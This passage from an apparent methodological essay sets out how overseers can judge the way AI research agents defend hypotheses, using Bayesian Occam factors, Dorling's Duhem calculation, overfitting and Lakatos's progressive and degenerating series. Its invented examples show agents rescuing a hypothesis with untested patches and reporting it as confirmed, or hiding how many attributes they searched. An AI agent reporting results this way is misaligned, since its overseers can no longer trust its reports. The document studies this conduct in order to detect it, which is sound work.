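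6. Did the agent test that implication after writing the patch, using results it had not yet seen? If the patch passed, code a supported patch. If it failed and the agent kept it anyway, code ad hoc rescue. If there was no test, or the test was inconclusive, go on.
7. Does theory or background knowledge give a reason to believe the patch rather than its negation, without assuming that the core hypothesis is true? If so, code a patch with theoretical support and no successful test. If not, code ad hoc rescue, unless the agent reported its hypothesis as unresolved.

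The last three questions require knowledge of the subject, so nobody could answer them by hand for thousands of records. The automatic systems can narrow down which records to read. Good candidates are records that show a contradiction without repair or a stalled revision, and those with contradictions that Open-Endedness Bench counts as resolved or leaves out because the agent blamed a broken run.

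#### An invented example

Suppose an agent is testing whether removing duplicate documents from training data improves a language model, as measured by a lower loss. The loss is 3.41 without the duplicates and 3.38 with them, and repeated runs usually differ by about 0.01. The agent writes, "The learning rate was probably too low." It doubles the learning rate, retrains only the model without duplicates, and gets a loss of 3.36. It then reports that removing duplicates lowers the loss by 0.02 once the learning rate is right.

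In Chinn and Brewer's taxonomy, this is a peripheral change. Open-Endedness Bench would probably count the contradiction as resolved, because a run with the change passed. A graph like those Ríos-García and colleagues use could show the change as a refutation-driven revision followed by a test.

The procedure gives a different answer. The hypothesis implied a lower loss for the model without duplicates, but in the first comparison its loss was 0.03 higher, about three times the usual variation between runs (question 1). The agent used the result (question 2), kept its hypothesis (question 3) and changed an assumption about the learning rate (question 4). For this patch to save the hypothesis, the low learning rate must have held back the model without duplicates more than the model with them. Then if the agent also doubled the learning rate for the model with duplicates, that model's loss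 should stay above 3.36 (question 5).

The agent never ran that experiment (question 6). The new loss of 3.36 is not a substitute, because it shows only that a higher learning rate helped one of the two models. The agent's reason for the patch applies equally to both models, so it is no reason to think one was harmed more than the other (question 7). The agent reported its hypothesis as confirmed, so the code is ad hoc rescue.

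One more training run, of the model with duplicates at the higher learning rate, could change the code. If the loss reached 3.33, the patch would have failed, because removing duplicates would still make the loss 0.03 worse. If the loss stayed at 3.39, the patch would have passed a test that it could have failed, and the code would change to "supported patch". At 3.37, the difference would be within the usual variation, and the agent would have to repeat both runs before claiming anything.

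## Calculating what a patch costs

A reader can use probability theory to estimate how much a patch has weakened the hypothesis, which codes such as "ad hoc rescue" and "supported patch" do not show. A patch with an adjustable quantity could have fitted many different results, so it gave little probability to the one that occurred. A patch may also have been improbable from the start, such as one claiming that a simulator that otherwise works doubled a count of hydrogens.

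### The penalty for an adjustable quantity

Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, treats a core hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions as a single model, M. Suppose M contains a quantity θ whose value nobody knows in advance. The probability that M gives to the data D is then an average over all the values θ could have:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ.

The term p(θ | M) is the *prior*, which gives the plausibility of each value before the data arrive. The whole average is the model's *marginal likelihood*. The *Bayes factor* is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods:

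B = p(D | M₁) / p(D | M₂).

The new odds on M₁ against M₂ are the earlier odds multiplied by B. If the two models were equally probable before and B is 10, M₁ is now ten times as probable as M₂.

Suppose an agent's prediction misses an instrument's readings, and the agent blames an unknown calibration error. Beforehand, the error could equally well have had any value in a range of 100 units, so the prior is 1/100 throughout that range. The readings then fix the error with a standard error of 2. Plotted against the size of the calibration error, the probability of the readings is a bell curve. If its height at the best-fitting value is L, the area under it is 2√(2π)L, or about 5L. The marginal likelihood is this area multiplied by the prior:

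5L × 1/100 = 0.05L.

Averaging reduces the best fit to a twentieth of its value. This reduction is called the *Occam factor*, after Ockham's razor, the principle that an explanation should be no more complicated than necessary. A second adjustable quantity of the same kind would reduce the fit to a four-hundredth of its value.

The unpatched model fixes the calibration error at zero. If its prediction misses by z standard errors, the readings have probability Le^(−z²/2) under that model, so the patched model does better only if z is above about 2.4. At a miss of two standard errors, the unpatched model is favored by a factor of 2.7, and the agent should attribute the miss to noise. At five, the patched model is favored by a factor of about 13,000. The penalty therefore discourages an agent from explaining away small discrepancies, but after a large one, almost any patch will look worthwhile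 if the only alternative is the unpatched hypothesis. The comparison is more informative when it includes a rival hypothesis that predicts the result without adjustment.

Such a rival can win even if both models fit perfectly. MacKay (2003) asks what follows −1, 3, 7, 11. The obvious rule, "add 4", gives 15. Replacing each number x with −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11 produces the same sequence but then gives −19.9. Suppose the first number and the amount added could each have been any whole number from −50 to 50. A rule of the form "add n" then gives this sequence a probability of 1/101², or about 1 in 10,000. If each of the cubic rule's three coefficients could have been any multiple of 1/11 in the same range, the cubic form gives it a probability of about 1 in 135 billion.

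### Einstein against an adjusted Newton

Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, apply this reasoning to Mercury's orbit. Proposals for reconciling the orbit with Newton's theory included Vulcan, a ring of matter around the Sun, a slightly flattened Sun, and Newcomb's suggestion that gravity weakens with a power of distance that isn't exactly 2. Each had a quantity astronomers could adjust to fit the data, so Jefferys and Berger group them into one "fudged Newtonian" theory.

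The data come from a 1921 paper by Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who opposed relativity and still believed in the ring. Poor gave Mercury's unexplained motion as 41.6 arcseconds per century, with an uncertainty equivalent to a standard deviation of 2.0. General relativity predicted 42.9 and had no adjustable parameters. A bell curve centred on 42.9 with that standard deviation has a height of 0.16 at 41.6.

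For the fudged theory, Jefferys and Berger centred the prior for the extra motion on zero, since large departures from Newton were less believable than small ones. They gave it a standard deviation of 50 arcseconds, because an influence that shifted Mercury's orbit by 100 would also have disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice. Adding the measurement error gives a standard deviation of √(50² + 2²) = 50.04 and a height of 0.0056 at 41.6. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two heights, 28.6 in favour of Einstein.

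Astronomers could have adjusted the fudged theory to give exactly 41.6, and its height there would have been 0.20, slightly higher than Einstein's. Averaging over all the values the theory might have given reduced that height by a factor of about 35.

The choice of 50 looks arbitrary, so Jefferys and Berger tried every other width. The Bayes factor never fell below 27.76. They also dropped the bell shape and required only that the prior be symmetric about zero and decrease on both sides. The Bayes factor is then at least

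√(2/π) × (|D_F| + √(2 ln(|D_F| + 1.2))) × e^(−D_E²/2),

where D_E and D_F are the distances of the observation from Einstein's prediction and from zero, in standard deviations. With D_E = −0.65 and D_F = 20.8, this comes to 15. A reader who does not trust the range an agent gives for its patch can use the same approach, and calculate the result that is most favourable to the patch.

This protection depends on centring the prior without looking at the data. If defenders of Newton had centred it on 41.6 after seeing Poor's figure, and made it as narrow as they liked, the Bayes factor would have fallen to 0.8 and slightly favoured the fudge. An agent's range for a patch therefore has to come from something it knew before the contrary result, such as the instrument's specification.

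The result depends even more on which rival the patched theory is compared with. Newton's unadjusted theory predicted zero, 20.8 standard deviations from the observation, so the fudged theory is favored over it by a factor of more than 10⁹⁰. A program that compared each patch only with the unpatched hypothesis would have accepted Vulcan, the ring and the flattened Sun.

The Neptune hypothesis also had adjustable quantities, including the planet's mass and orbit. Costa says that the proposal still raised the marginal likelihood of Newton's theory, compared with blaming Uranus's irregular motion on measurement errors. The planet's discovery then added new evidence, which the quantities had not been adjusted to fit. Galle found the planet within a degree of its predicted position, and a planet placed at random around the zodiac would be that close with probability 2/360, or 1 in 180.

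### When a failed prediction should count against the auxiliary assumption

When evidence contradicts a hypothesis, blaming an auxiliary assumption can be rational. Jon Dorling showed this in 1979 with a case from the history of astronomy, and *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) restates the calculation. Gershman (2019) notes that psychologists often treat resistance to contrary evidence as a flaw in human reasoning.

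The Moon appears to speed up very slowly over the centuries. Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to have derived the effect from Newton's theory, until Adams found an error in the mathematics. The corrected calculation disagreed with the observations. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and dropped the assumption that influences such as tidal friction changed the Earth's rotation too little to affect the Moon's apparent motion.

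H stands for Newton's theory and A for that auxiliary assumption. Dorling estimates that a typical astronomer would have given H a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6, and treats the two as independent. If both are true, the observed speeding-up is impossible. If A is false, some unknown influence is at work, and Dorling gives it a 1 in 20 chance of producing an effect of the right size and direction. If A is true and H is false, a rival theory of gravity has to explain the effect. Most rivals explained it no better than Newton's theory did, so Dorling assumes that only a fiftieth of them, weighted by their probability, would produce anything like it. Multiplying that by the same 1 in 20 gives the effect a probability of 1 in 1,000 in this case.

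| Newton's theory (H) | Auxiliary assumption (A) | Prior probability | Probability of the observation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 1/20 | 0.018 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 1/1,000 | 0.00006 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 1/20 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.02006. Newton's theory, H, is true in rows that contribute 0.018 of this, so its probability after the failed prediction is 0.018/0.02006, or 0.897, only slightly lower than before. The probability of the auxiliary assumption, A, falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

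One might think this happened because H was more probable than A to begin with. Dorling shows that it didn't. With H at 0.6 and A at 0.9, H falls only to 0.56, while A falls to 0.067. What matters most is how well the rivals do. If r is the share of rivals that would produce the result with A true, the calculation reduces to

new odds on H = old odds on H / (1 + r × old odds on A).

When r is small, the probability of H drops little unless A was almost certain. When r is close to 1, H can become very improbable. For example, if H starts at 0.9, A starts at 0.99 and r is 1, the probability of H falls to 0.08. Dorling places Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline among the cases where r is close to 1, because most rival theories predicted that living standards would rise.

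#### The chemistry agent's odds

The formula also applies to the isopropyl ester, here with invented numbers. Suppose the agent was 90% sure of the ester, and the simulator had a 1 in 1,000 chance of miscounting hydrogens. Suppose also that a quarter of the rival structures, weighted by probability, would give a three-hydrogen signal in that place. Even if a miscounting simulator were certain to produce the observed mismatch, the probability of the ester would fall to 3.5%.

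A reader who doubts the 1 in 1,000 can calculate how high the chance of a miscount would have to be for the ester to stay more likely than not. With the other numbers unchanged, it would have to be above about 3%. The agent could have measured that chance by simulating compounds with known spectra. If it had simulated 100 and found no miscount, it could have said with 95% confidence that the rate was below 3%. An overseer who expects many agents to use the same simulator could run this check once and give them all the result.

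#### Are the probabilities made up?

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, calls Dorling's calculation a homework problem because it starts from the astronomers' verdict and looks for probabilities that lead to it. Someone who swapped the probabilities of the theory and the assumption would blame the theory instead. Mayo also objects that a prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory leaves only 0.1 for all the alternatives combined, including those nobody had thought of.

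Lowering that prior makes little difference by itself. If the probability of H starts at 0.5, it falls only to 0.49. But once unknown theories make up a large share of the rivals, it is hard to justify assuming that only one in fifty would explain the Moon's motion. If half of them would, the probability of H falls from 0.5 to 0.36. Mayo's objection is therefore more damaging to Dorling's estimate of r than to the prior.

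Mayo also distinguishes between having too little evidence to rule out an error in an auxiliary assumption and having positive evidence of one, and this distinction applies directly to agents' logs. A fall in the assumption's probability to 0.003 implies positive evidence, but the failed prediction alone shows only that the assumption might be wrong. On Mayo's view, scientists may blame tidal friction only after that explanation has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. The decision procedure makes the same distinction by giving different codes to patches that have passed a test and patches that have only theoretical support. An agent can use Dorling's calculation to choose which assumption to test first, and should then run the test.

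### Strevens and the attempt to isolate the blame

The philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a different calculation in 2001. It isolates the change in H that comes only from learning that H and A are not both true. If the two are independent,

P(H | not both) = P(H)(1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(H)P(A)).

With Dorling's priors, this formula gives 0.36/0.46, or 0.78, compared with 0.90 on Dorling's calculation. It is much easier to use because it requires no estimate of how well rival theories explain the result. It also accounts for the common intuition that a failed prediction counts more against a hypothesis when the auxiliary assumptions were well established.

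Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's formula rests on a much stronger idealisation than it appears to. An observation usually contains more information than the failure of one prediction. The formula gives the full change in H's probability only if that extra information does not favour H or its rivals, which in Dorling's formula means setting r to 1. In the lunar case, the extra information favoured Newton's theory because most rivals also failed to predict the observed effect. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two approaches and favours Dorling's.

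Strevens can fairly answer, as a matter of philosophy, that the formula is meant to isolate only one part of the change, but someone judging an agent needs the total. For the chemistry agent, Strevens's formula would put the ester at 0.9%, compared with 3.5% when the calculation includes how few rivals predict three hydrogens. Either figure is low enough to reject the ester, but in a closer case the choice of formula could change the verdict. Strevens's version is best kept for results that the agent recorded only as failures, without a measured value.

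### Accommodation as overfitting

A patch made to fit a known result *accommodates* that result. Under Worrall's rule, a fact used to build a patch gives it no support. Hitchcock and Sober (2004) propose a less strict view in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against *overfitting*, which means fitting the random noise in the data along with the real pattern.

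Jefferys and Berger illustrate the danger with an experiment from 1608, in which Galileo rolled a ball down a slope from various heights and measured how far it flew after leaving the edge of a table. A sixth-degree polynomial in the height passes exactly through all seven data points, and a quadratic misses them slightly. Outside the measured range, the quadratic gives reasonable predictions, while the sixth-degree polynomial gives implausible distances. The sixth-degree polynomial fits the errors in Galileo's measurements along with the law of motion.

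One guard is a penalty for complexity. *Akaike's criterion*, which *Model Selection* discusses, subtracts 1 from the logarithm of the best fit for each adjustable quantity, which multiplies the fit by 0.37. This penalty is much lighter than the 0.05 in the calibration example, but it needs no prior. Another guard is to hold back some data, as in the Lock Before Reveal rule. A log can show whether an agent used either guard, so Hitchcock and Sober's condition is easier to check for an agent than for a human scientist whose notebooks are incomplete.

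Looking at the data before forming a hypothesis also has advantages. Chen (2025), in *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing*, models a researcher who picks the candidate with the highest measured quality. Suppose there are 100 candidates, and both their true quality and the measurement error follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner's measured quality will average about 3.5 and its true quality about 1.8, which is still much better than the average of 0 for a candidate picked at random. Chen concludes that forming theories after seeing the data is usually the best policy in economics, where large data sets are available.

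That conclusion holds only if the goal is to find a good idea, such as an investment strategy that will keep working. Someone who wants to know whether a particular hypothesis survived a contrary result needs an estimate that doesn't exaggerate the evidence for it.

### Description length in place of priors

Most patches that agents write are sentences, and a sentence has no obvious prior. A practical substitute is to measure its description length in bits. In *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), MacKay describes bits and description lengths as a language that complements likelihoods and Occam factors.

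An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits to record something with probability p. The *description length* of a patched hypothesis is the number of bits needed to state the patch plus the number needed to state the data given the patch. A patch reduces the description length if it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it takes to state. In the calibration example, an Occam factor of 0.05 corresponds to −log₂ 0.05, or 4.3 bits, which is the number of bits needed to pick out one of twenty distinguishable values for the calibration error.

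A vague patch such as "simulations can have errors" takes only four words to state, but it doesn't shorten the description of the spectrum, because someone who knows only that the simulation was wrong still needs to be told that the measured signal had three hydrogens. A more specific patch, that the simulator doubles the methyl count of isopropyl groups, takes longer to state but shortens that description. The extra length is worthwhile only if the patch also saves bits on other isopropyl compounds.

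The number of bits needed to describe a patch depends on the description language. An agent can make a complicated exception look simple by inventing a short name for it. The overseer should therefore define the list of possible patches before the run, for example as the settings in a configuration file or the columns in a table of data-set properties. Choosing one item from a list of N then takes log₂ N bits, whatever the item is called.

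### Six data sets and twenty attributes

Suppose an agent's method helps on some of six data sets and fails on the others. The agent searches 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a data set is small or contains images, for one that separates the successes from the failures. As in the earlier example with fifty properties, assume a fair coin toss decides whether each data set has each attribute.

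With six data sets, each attribute has a 1 in 32 chance of being a perfect separator, counting both directions (yes for every success and no for every failure, or the reverse). The chance that at least one of the 20 is perfect is

1 − (31/32)²⁰ ≈ 0.47.

So an agent with only noise can report something like "my method works on small data sets" almost half the time. Stating six coin-toss outcomes directly takes 6 bits, while naming one of 20 attributes and its direction takes log₂ 20 + 1, or 5.3 bits. The patch saves 0.7 bits, which is a Bayes factor of 1.6 in its favor over the claim that the outcomes were random. This is negligible evidence for the patch, even though it fits every data point.

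If the agent uses the attribute to predict the results on four new data sets, its probability of getting all four right by chance is 1/16. Four correct predictions therefore multiply the Bayes factor by 16. The table shows how both figures depend on the number of attributes searched, assuming exactly one attribute perfectly separated the first six data sets.

| Attributes searched | Chance of at least one perfect separator in noise | Bayes factor after six data sets | Bayes factor after four correct predictions |
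|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 32 | 512 |
| 5 | 15% | 6.4 | 102 |
| 20 | 47% | 1.6 | 26 |
| 100 | 96% | 0.32 | 5.1 |

The final report could be identical in all four rows, so a reader who doesn't know how many attributes the agent searched cannot tell strong evidence from evidence that slightly favours chance. The log must therefore record every patch the agent tried, including those it discarded.

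The same arithmetic supports Hitchcock and Sober. An agent that searched 20 attributes with all ten data sets in view would find a perfect separator by chance 3.8% of the time. An agent that fitted six data sets, chose one separator and then predicted the other four would succeed by chance 2.9% of the time. Predicting the last four therefore offers little advantage over fitting all ten, as long as the reader knows how many attributes the agent searched. If the reader doesn't know, fresh data are much safer, because an attribute chosen beforehand has a 1 in 16 chance of predicting all four by luck, however many the agent searched.

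### Obstacles to routine use

Readers rarely know the prior probability that an auxiliary assumption is false. They can measure how often a simulator or code library fails on cases with known answers, but an assumption about a single event, such as whether one batch of samples was mislabelled, has no such failure rate. A reader can still report a threshold, as in the 3% calculation, and let others judge whether the actual probability is likely to exceed it.

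Defining the alternatives is often harder. The Bayes factor for Mercury was informative because general relativity predicted a specific value. When a training method fails, the alternative to the agent's hypothesis is usually "something else is going on", which doesn't specify how probable any particular result is. Nobody can list every reason a neural network might perform badly, whereas chemists can sometimes list every plausible structure with the right formula. An overseer can ask the agent, or preferably a second agent, to name a specific rival hypothesis and what it predicts. The resulting Bayes factor compares the patch only with that rival, so it is not the probability that the patch is true.

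Searches are also hard to count. If an agent runs a script that loops over 20 columns, the log records all 20. If the base model reads a table with 20 columns and then writes that the method works on small data sets, the log records only one patch, although the model may have considered every column. Counting every attribute in the agent's context as searched is the cautious choice, but even that count is too low if the model learned other facts about the data sets in training.

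An overseer who runs many agents and reads only the best report adds another uncounted search. Suppose ten agents each search their own 20 irrelevant attributes. The chance that at least one agent finds an attribute that perfectly separates six data sets is 99.8%. If each agent that finds one then tests it on four new data sets, the chance that at least one patch passes is still 26%. The count therefore has to include every run on the question, even those that ended without a report.

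## Judging a series of patches

A successful patch can belong to a theory in decline, and a patch with no support can turn out to be correct. Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, finds examples of both in the history of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons emit light when they jump between fixed orbits.

Bohr published the model in 1913. It gave the known lines in hydrogen's spectrum, but not a further series that Alfred Fowler had produced from a tube of hydrogen and helium, which physicists also attributed to hydrogen. Bohr said that these lines came from helium atoms that had lost an electron, and predicted correctly that a tube of helium and chlorine would also produce them. Fowler then pointed out that the wavelengths were slightly off. Bohr had treated the nucleus as fixed, although the nucleus and the electron both circle their common centre of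 gravity. Correcting for this made a constant in the formula 4.0016 times as large for helium as for hydrogen, instead of exactly 4, and Fowler accepted the result.

Later patches to Bohr's theory were weaker. When the formula for the spectra of two-atom molecules failed, Bohr's followers replaced m² with m(m + 1), where m is a whole number that labels the energy levels. The new formula fitted the data, but nothing in the theory explained the change. m(m + 1) later followed from the principles of wave mechanics, which replaced Bohr's theory in the mid-1920s. Judging the theory by either patch alone would have been misleading, because the helium patch gave no sign that the theory would stall, and the lack of an explanation for m(m + 1) would have led to rejecting a correct formula.

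Lakatos therefore judged whole series of changes. A series is *progressive* if every change adds new content and that content is confirmed now and then. It is *degenerating* if the changes only explain away failures, or if their new predictions keep failing. A progressive series can include an untested patch. Lakatos also notes that the same theories and evidence can form either kind of series, depending on whether the theories or the evidence came first, so a reader needs the order of events as well as the final list of patches.

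### Finding the core and the belt

Lakatos called the auxiliary assumptions around a programme's *hard core* the *protective belt*, because researchers blame them for failed predictions instead of the core. Researchers decide to protect the core, as Newton's followers did when they resolved to blame something other than his laws whenever a planet strayed from its predicted orbit. Agents seldom announce such a decision, so a reader has to infer it from what the agent changes and what it leaves alone.

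Suppose an agent is testing whether a small language model learns more from the same text if it sees the easy passages first. It sorts the passages by length, trains one model on the sorted text and another on shuffled text, and finds no difference in loss. Meehl, in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), lists the kinds of assumption that stand between a theory and a prediction, which helps to find those that the agent never stated:

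- other theories that the prediction needs (short passages are easier)
- assumptions about instruments (the sorting code and the loss calculation work)
- the assumption that all else is equal (the two runs differ only in the order of the text)
- the experimental conditions (the agent ran the settings it meant to run)

After each contrary result, the reader marks which of these claims the agent changed. Anything it changed belongs to the belt. If every failed prediction relied on a claim and the agent never changed it, that claim is a candidate for the core. Some candidates, such as the assumption that the computer adds correctly, went unchanged only because nobody had reason to doubt them. To separate these from the core, the reader can ask which claim the project would be pointless without. In this example, that claim is "easy passages first helps".

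The core claim may have come from the user's instructions. An agent told to "show that sorting helps" has less freedom to drop the claim than one told to find out whether sorting helps, so a reader should record which instruction the agent was given.

The core can also change. Lakatos says a programme's core develops slowly, by trial and error, but an agent's core may develop that way in an afternoon. If the agent changes "easy passages first helps" to "the order of passages matters", almost any result will fit. The reader should record the core as it stood at the first contrary result, treat a weaker version as narrowing, and start a new series if the agent replaces the claim.

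### The missing time limit

Lakatos allowed a degenerating programme to recover and set no deadline for it to do so. The programme only needs a new version that adds content, some of which is then confirmed. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend concluded that this standard forbids nothing, and compared it to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* presents the argument as a dilemma. If scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will lose some that would have recovered. If they may keep them as long as they like, the standard is hard to distinguish from "anything goes".

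#### Prout's hypothesis

Lakatos's best example of a recovery began in 1815, when the physician William Prout proposed that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen atoms. If so, the atomic weight of every pure element should be a whole number, counting hydrogen as 1. Chlorine's measured weight was 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and worked to improve purification. Some results moved closer to whole numbers, but chlorine's did not, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas declared the hypothesis unfounded. Jean Marignac replied that Stas's experiments were exact but that the chemical methods might still be imperfect. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were averages over different kinds of atom. The new methods he proposed for separating them failed.

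Crookes was right that atomic weights are averages. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school found that atoms of one element can differ in weight while behaving identically in every chemical reaction. About 76% of chlorine atoms weigh close to 35 and 24% weigh close to 37, and 0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 ≈ 35.5. A chemist who rejected Prout's idea in 1860 would have rejected an idea that was close to the truth.

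The case is weaker support for persistence than it looks. Lakatos admits to tidying the history, and Prout actually denied that there were any exceptions and gave chlorine's weight as exactly 36. More importantly, although Prout's idea survived, the explanation for the exceptions came from a different line of research. His supporters spent decades purifying samples chemically and never tried to separate atoms of one element by physical means. Lakatos also chose the example knowing how it ended, and the astronomers who kept defending Vulcan were just as persistent.

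#### Keeping the score in the open

Lakatos replied to Feyerabend that his own standard is for appraising research programmes, not for deciding what anyone should work on. He said people may stay with a losing programme if they admit that it is losing, but the scores of the rival sides must be "recorded and publicly displayed at all times".

This reply is of little use to a funder, who has to decide where to spend money. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the problem as still open, and reports that Lakatos's surviving letters to Feyerabend contain many threats to demolish the argument but no counterargument. The score can also mislead. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, judged that the programme attributing group differences in average IQ to environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large rises in IQ scores from one generation to the next,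 which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme moved ahead of its rival.

The reply is much stronger as a rule about what people may claim. By "rejecting" a programme, Lakatos meant ceasing to work on it, but working on a hypothesis is different from reporting that the evidence supports it. An agent can spend its last hour on a failing hypothesis without misleading anyone, as long as its report says how the hypothesis has fared. Ad hoc rescue is a fault in what the agent concludes, so Feyerabend's objection does little to weaken the rule against it. Lakatos himself set some limits, saying that ad hoc explanations offered by stubborn defenders of a defeated programme should be rejected as unscientific.

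### Reasons for some stubbornness

Popper, who held that science advances by refuting theories, also thought that it needs some dogmatism. In *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), he argued that scientists who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are. The historian Thomas Kuhn went further, arguing that most research takes a shared framework for granted and that scientists blame a failed prediction on the researcher, not on the framework. He thought this commitment keeps scientists at detailed work long enough to find the anomalies that eventually overturn the framework.

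Both arguments depend on other people criticising the theory. A dogmatic physicist has colleagues who would be glad to prove the theory wrong, whereas an agent working alone both defends and judges its own hypothesis. Kuhn's point about detailed work applies better to agents. The agent that rejected six approaches in fourteen hours, with most of its time left, could have benefited from some of that commitment.

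The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a community does better if its members divide their labour among rival approaches, even when everyone agrees on which approach is most promising. Suppose ten researchers face two rival hypotheses, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with 40%. Each researcher who works on the right one has a 20% chance of proving it, independently of the others. If all ten choose the favourite, the chance that somebody succeeds is

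0.6 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 0.54.

If six work on the favourite and four on its rival, the chance is

0.6 × (1 − 0.8⁶) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.8⁴) = 0.68.

The four who persist with the less likely hypothesis raise the community's chances of success, whatever their reasons. Some may want the credit for being the only one to be right.

#### Ten copies of one model

Ten agents running on the same base model may all prefer the same hypothesis, which returns the community's chance of success to 0.54. Their successes may also not be independent. If the proof needs an idea that the model never produces, all ten will miss it. In the extreme case where the copies always succeed or fail together, ten agents working on the preferred hypothesis have a 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% chance of success, the same as one agent. Splitting them between the hypotheses raises that only to 20%.

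An overseer can fix the allocation of agents more easily than their lack of independence. Human researchers choose their own projects, but an overseer can assign four agents to the rival hypothesis. Making the agents' work more independent requires different base models, data or methods. Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025), in *The Denario project*, describe a research system that by default uses some models for writing code and others for criticising drafts. They chose the models by trial and error, so the arrangement isn't evidence that the critics miss different errors. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may well share some leanings.

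The argument for dividing labour among competing hypotheses can justify keeping an agent on an unpopular one, but it doesn't justify the agent in reporting that the hypothesis is doing well. And if ten copies of the agent all stubbornly keep to the same hypothesis, none of them works on the alternative.

### Earning the right to a defence

Under Meehl's rule, a theory deserves a defence only if it already has "money in the bank", meaning a record of successful predictions that would have been very unlikely if the theory were false. Correctly predicting rain in April adds almost nothing to a weather theory's record. Predicting which five days it will rain adds more, and predicting the amount for each day adds the most. A near miss also adds something if the prediction was precise. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* describes this approach as combining Popper's falsificationism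 with Lakatos's idea of progress.

A theory gains little support from predicting only that two groups will differ, as Meehl shows with a 550-item personality questionnaire. In a sample of thousands, men and women differed significantly on all but 43 items, although the designers had included fewer than a tenth of the items with sex differences in mind. A theory that predicted "some difference" on a random item would have been right 92% of the time.

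Meehl proposed a rough index of how much a result corroborates a theory. Let S be the width of the range of results that were plausible beforehand, I the width of the interval that the theory allows, and D the distance from the result to the nearest edge of that interval (zero if the result falls inside it). Then

corroboration = (1 − D/S) × (1 − I/S).

The first factor measures how close the prediction came, and the second how much it ruled out.

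Suppose the agent that sorts text by difficulty could plausibly change the loss by anything from a reduction of 0.10 to an increase of 0.10, so S is 0.20. The prediction "sorting will reduce the loss" allows half the range. The prediction "sorting will reduce the loss by 0.02 to 0.04" allows a tenth of it. If the loss then falls by 0.05, the scores are:

| Prediction | D/S | I/S | Corroboration |
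|---|---|---|---|
| Any reduction | 0 | 0.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| A reduction of 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86 |

A significance test would confirm the vague prediction, while the precise one has strictly failed. The index ranks the precise prediction higher, which seems right, since it was much more informative and missed by very little.

However, the index scores precise predictions too highly when they fail. If sorting makes no difference, the precise prediction still scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With results drawn at random from the whole range, it would average about 0.70. A small predicted effect is always close to zero, so a result of no effect counts as a near miss. An overseer can use the index to compare a vague success with a precise one, but should also record whether the prediction passed and whether a rival that predicted no effect did better.

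Taken literally, Meehl's rule would stop an agent from defending any hypothesis it has only just proposed, since a new hypothesis has no record of successful predictions. Lakatos called it "dangerous methodological cruelty" to hold the early versions of a research programme to strict refutation. A reasonable compromise is to let an agent make a few patches without such a record, and then require a risky prediction to succeed before allowing more.

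### A ledger for a run

A reader can apply these ideas by keeping four counts: patches made, patches with a novel prediction, predictions tested and predictions confirmed. The two invented agents below defend the claim that easy passages should come first, and they meet the same five contrary results. A "gain" is a reduction in loss compared with shuffled text.

| Contrary result | Agent A's patch | Agent A's test | Agent B's patch |
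|---|---|---|---|
| No gain on news articles | Length measures difficulty badly. Sorting by another model's loss will give a gain of 0.02 to 0.04 | Gain of 0.03 | Length is an imperfect measure of difficulty |
| No gain with a larger model | The learning rate is too low by the time the hard passages arrive. A constant rate will give a gain of 0.02 to 0.04 | No gain | Larger models are less predictable |
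| No gain on computer code | Code is hard when it relies on other files. Sorting by the number of files used will give a gain of 0.01 to 0.03 | Gain of 0.02 | Code is a special case |
| No gain after three passes through the text | Order matters only on the first pass. Stopping there will show a gain of 0.01 to 0.03 | Not run | Six passes would show a gain |
| No gain on chat transcripts | The transcripts are noisy | None possible | Loss does not capture everything a model learns |

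The counts are:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Patches made | 5 | 5 |
| Patches with a novel prediction | 4 | 1 |
| Predictions tested | 3 | 0 |
| Predictions confirmed | 2 | 0 |

The number of patches doesn't show which agent is doing better. Patches are easy to write, especially for a language model, which can produce a dozen plausible ones in a minute. Tests take time and money, and the agent can't control their results, so the lower rows matter more.

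Agent B's series is degenerating. Its one testable patch might be correct, but after five contrary results the agent has learned nothing new about its hypothesis. Several of its excuses resemble Agent A's. For example, both agents blamed passage length, but only Agent A named a better measure and tried it.

Agent A's series is progressive, although two confirmations out of three are modest evidence. If each prediction had a 20% chance of holding even with a wrong hypothesis, the chance of at least two of the three holding would be 10%. If the agent had predicted only "some gain", with a 50% chance each time, the chance would be 50%. The ledger should therefore include each prediction's exact wording and an estimate of how likely it was to succeed by luck.

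The counts also don't capture problems that span several patches. Meehl warned against gerrymandering, where a theorist adds an assumption to explain one failure without explaining why it doesn't apply to the other cases. Agent A measured difficulty one way for news and another way for code. If its measure for news also works for code, the code patch was unnecessary. If it doesn't, the agent needs to explain why, because an agent that is allowed to pick a new measure for every data set will usually find one that works.

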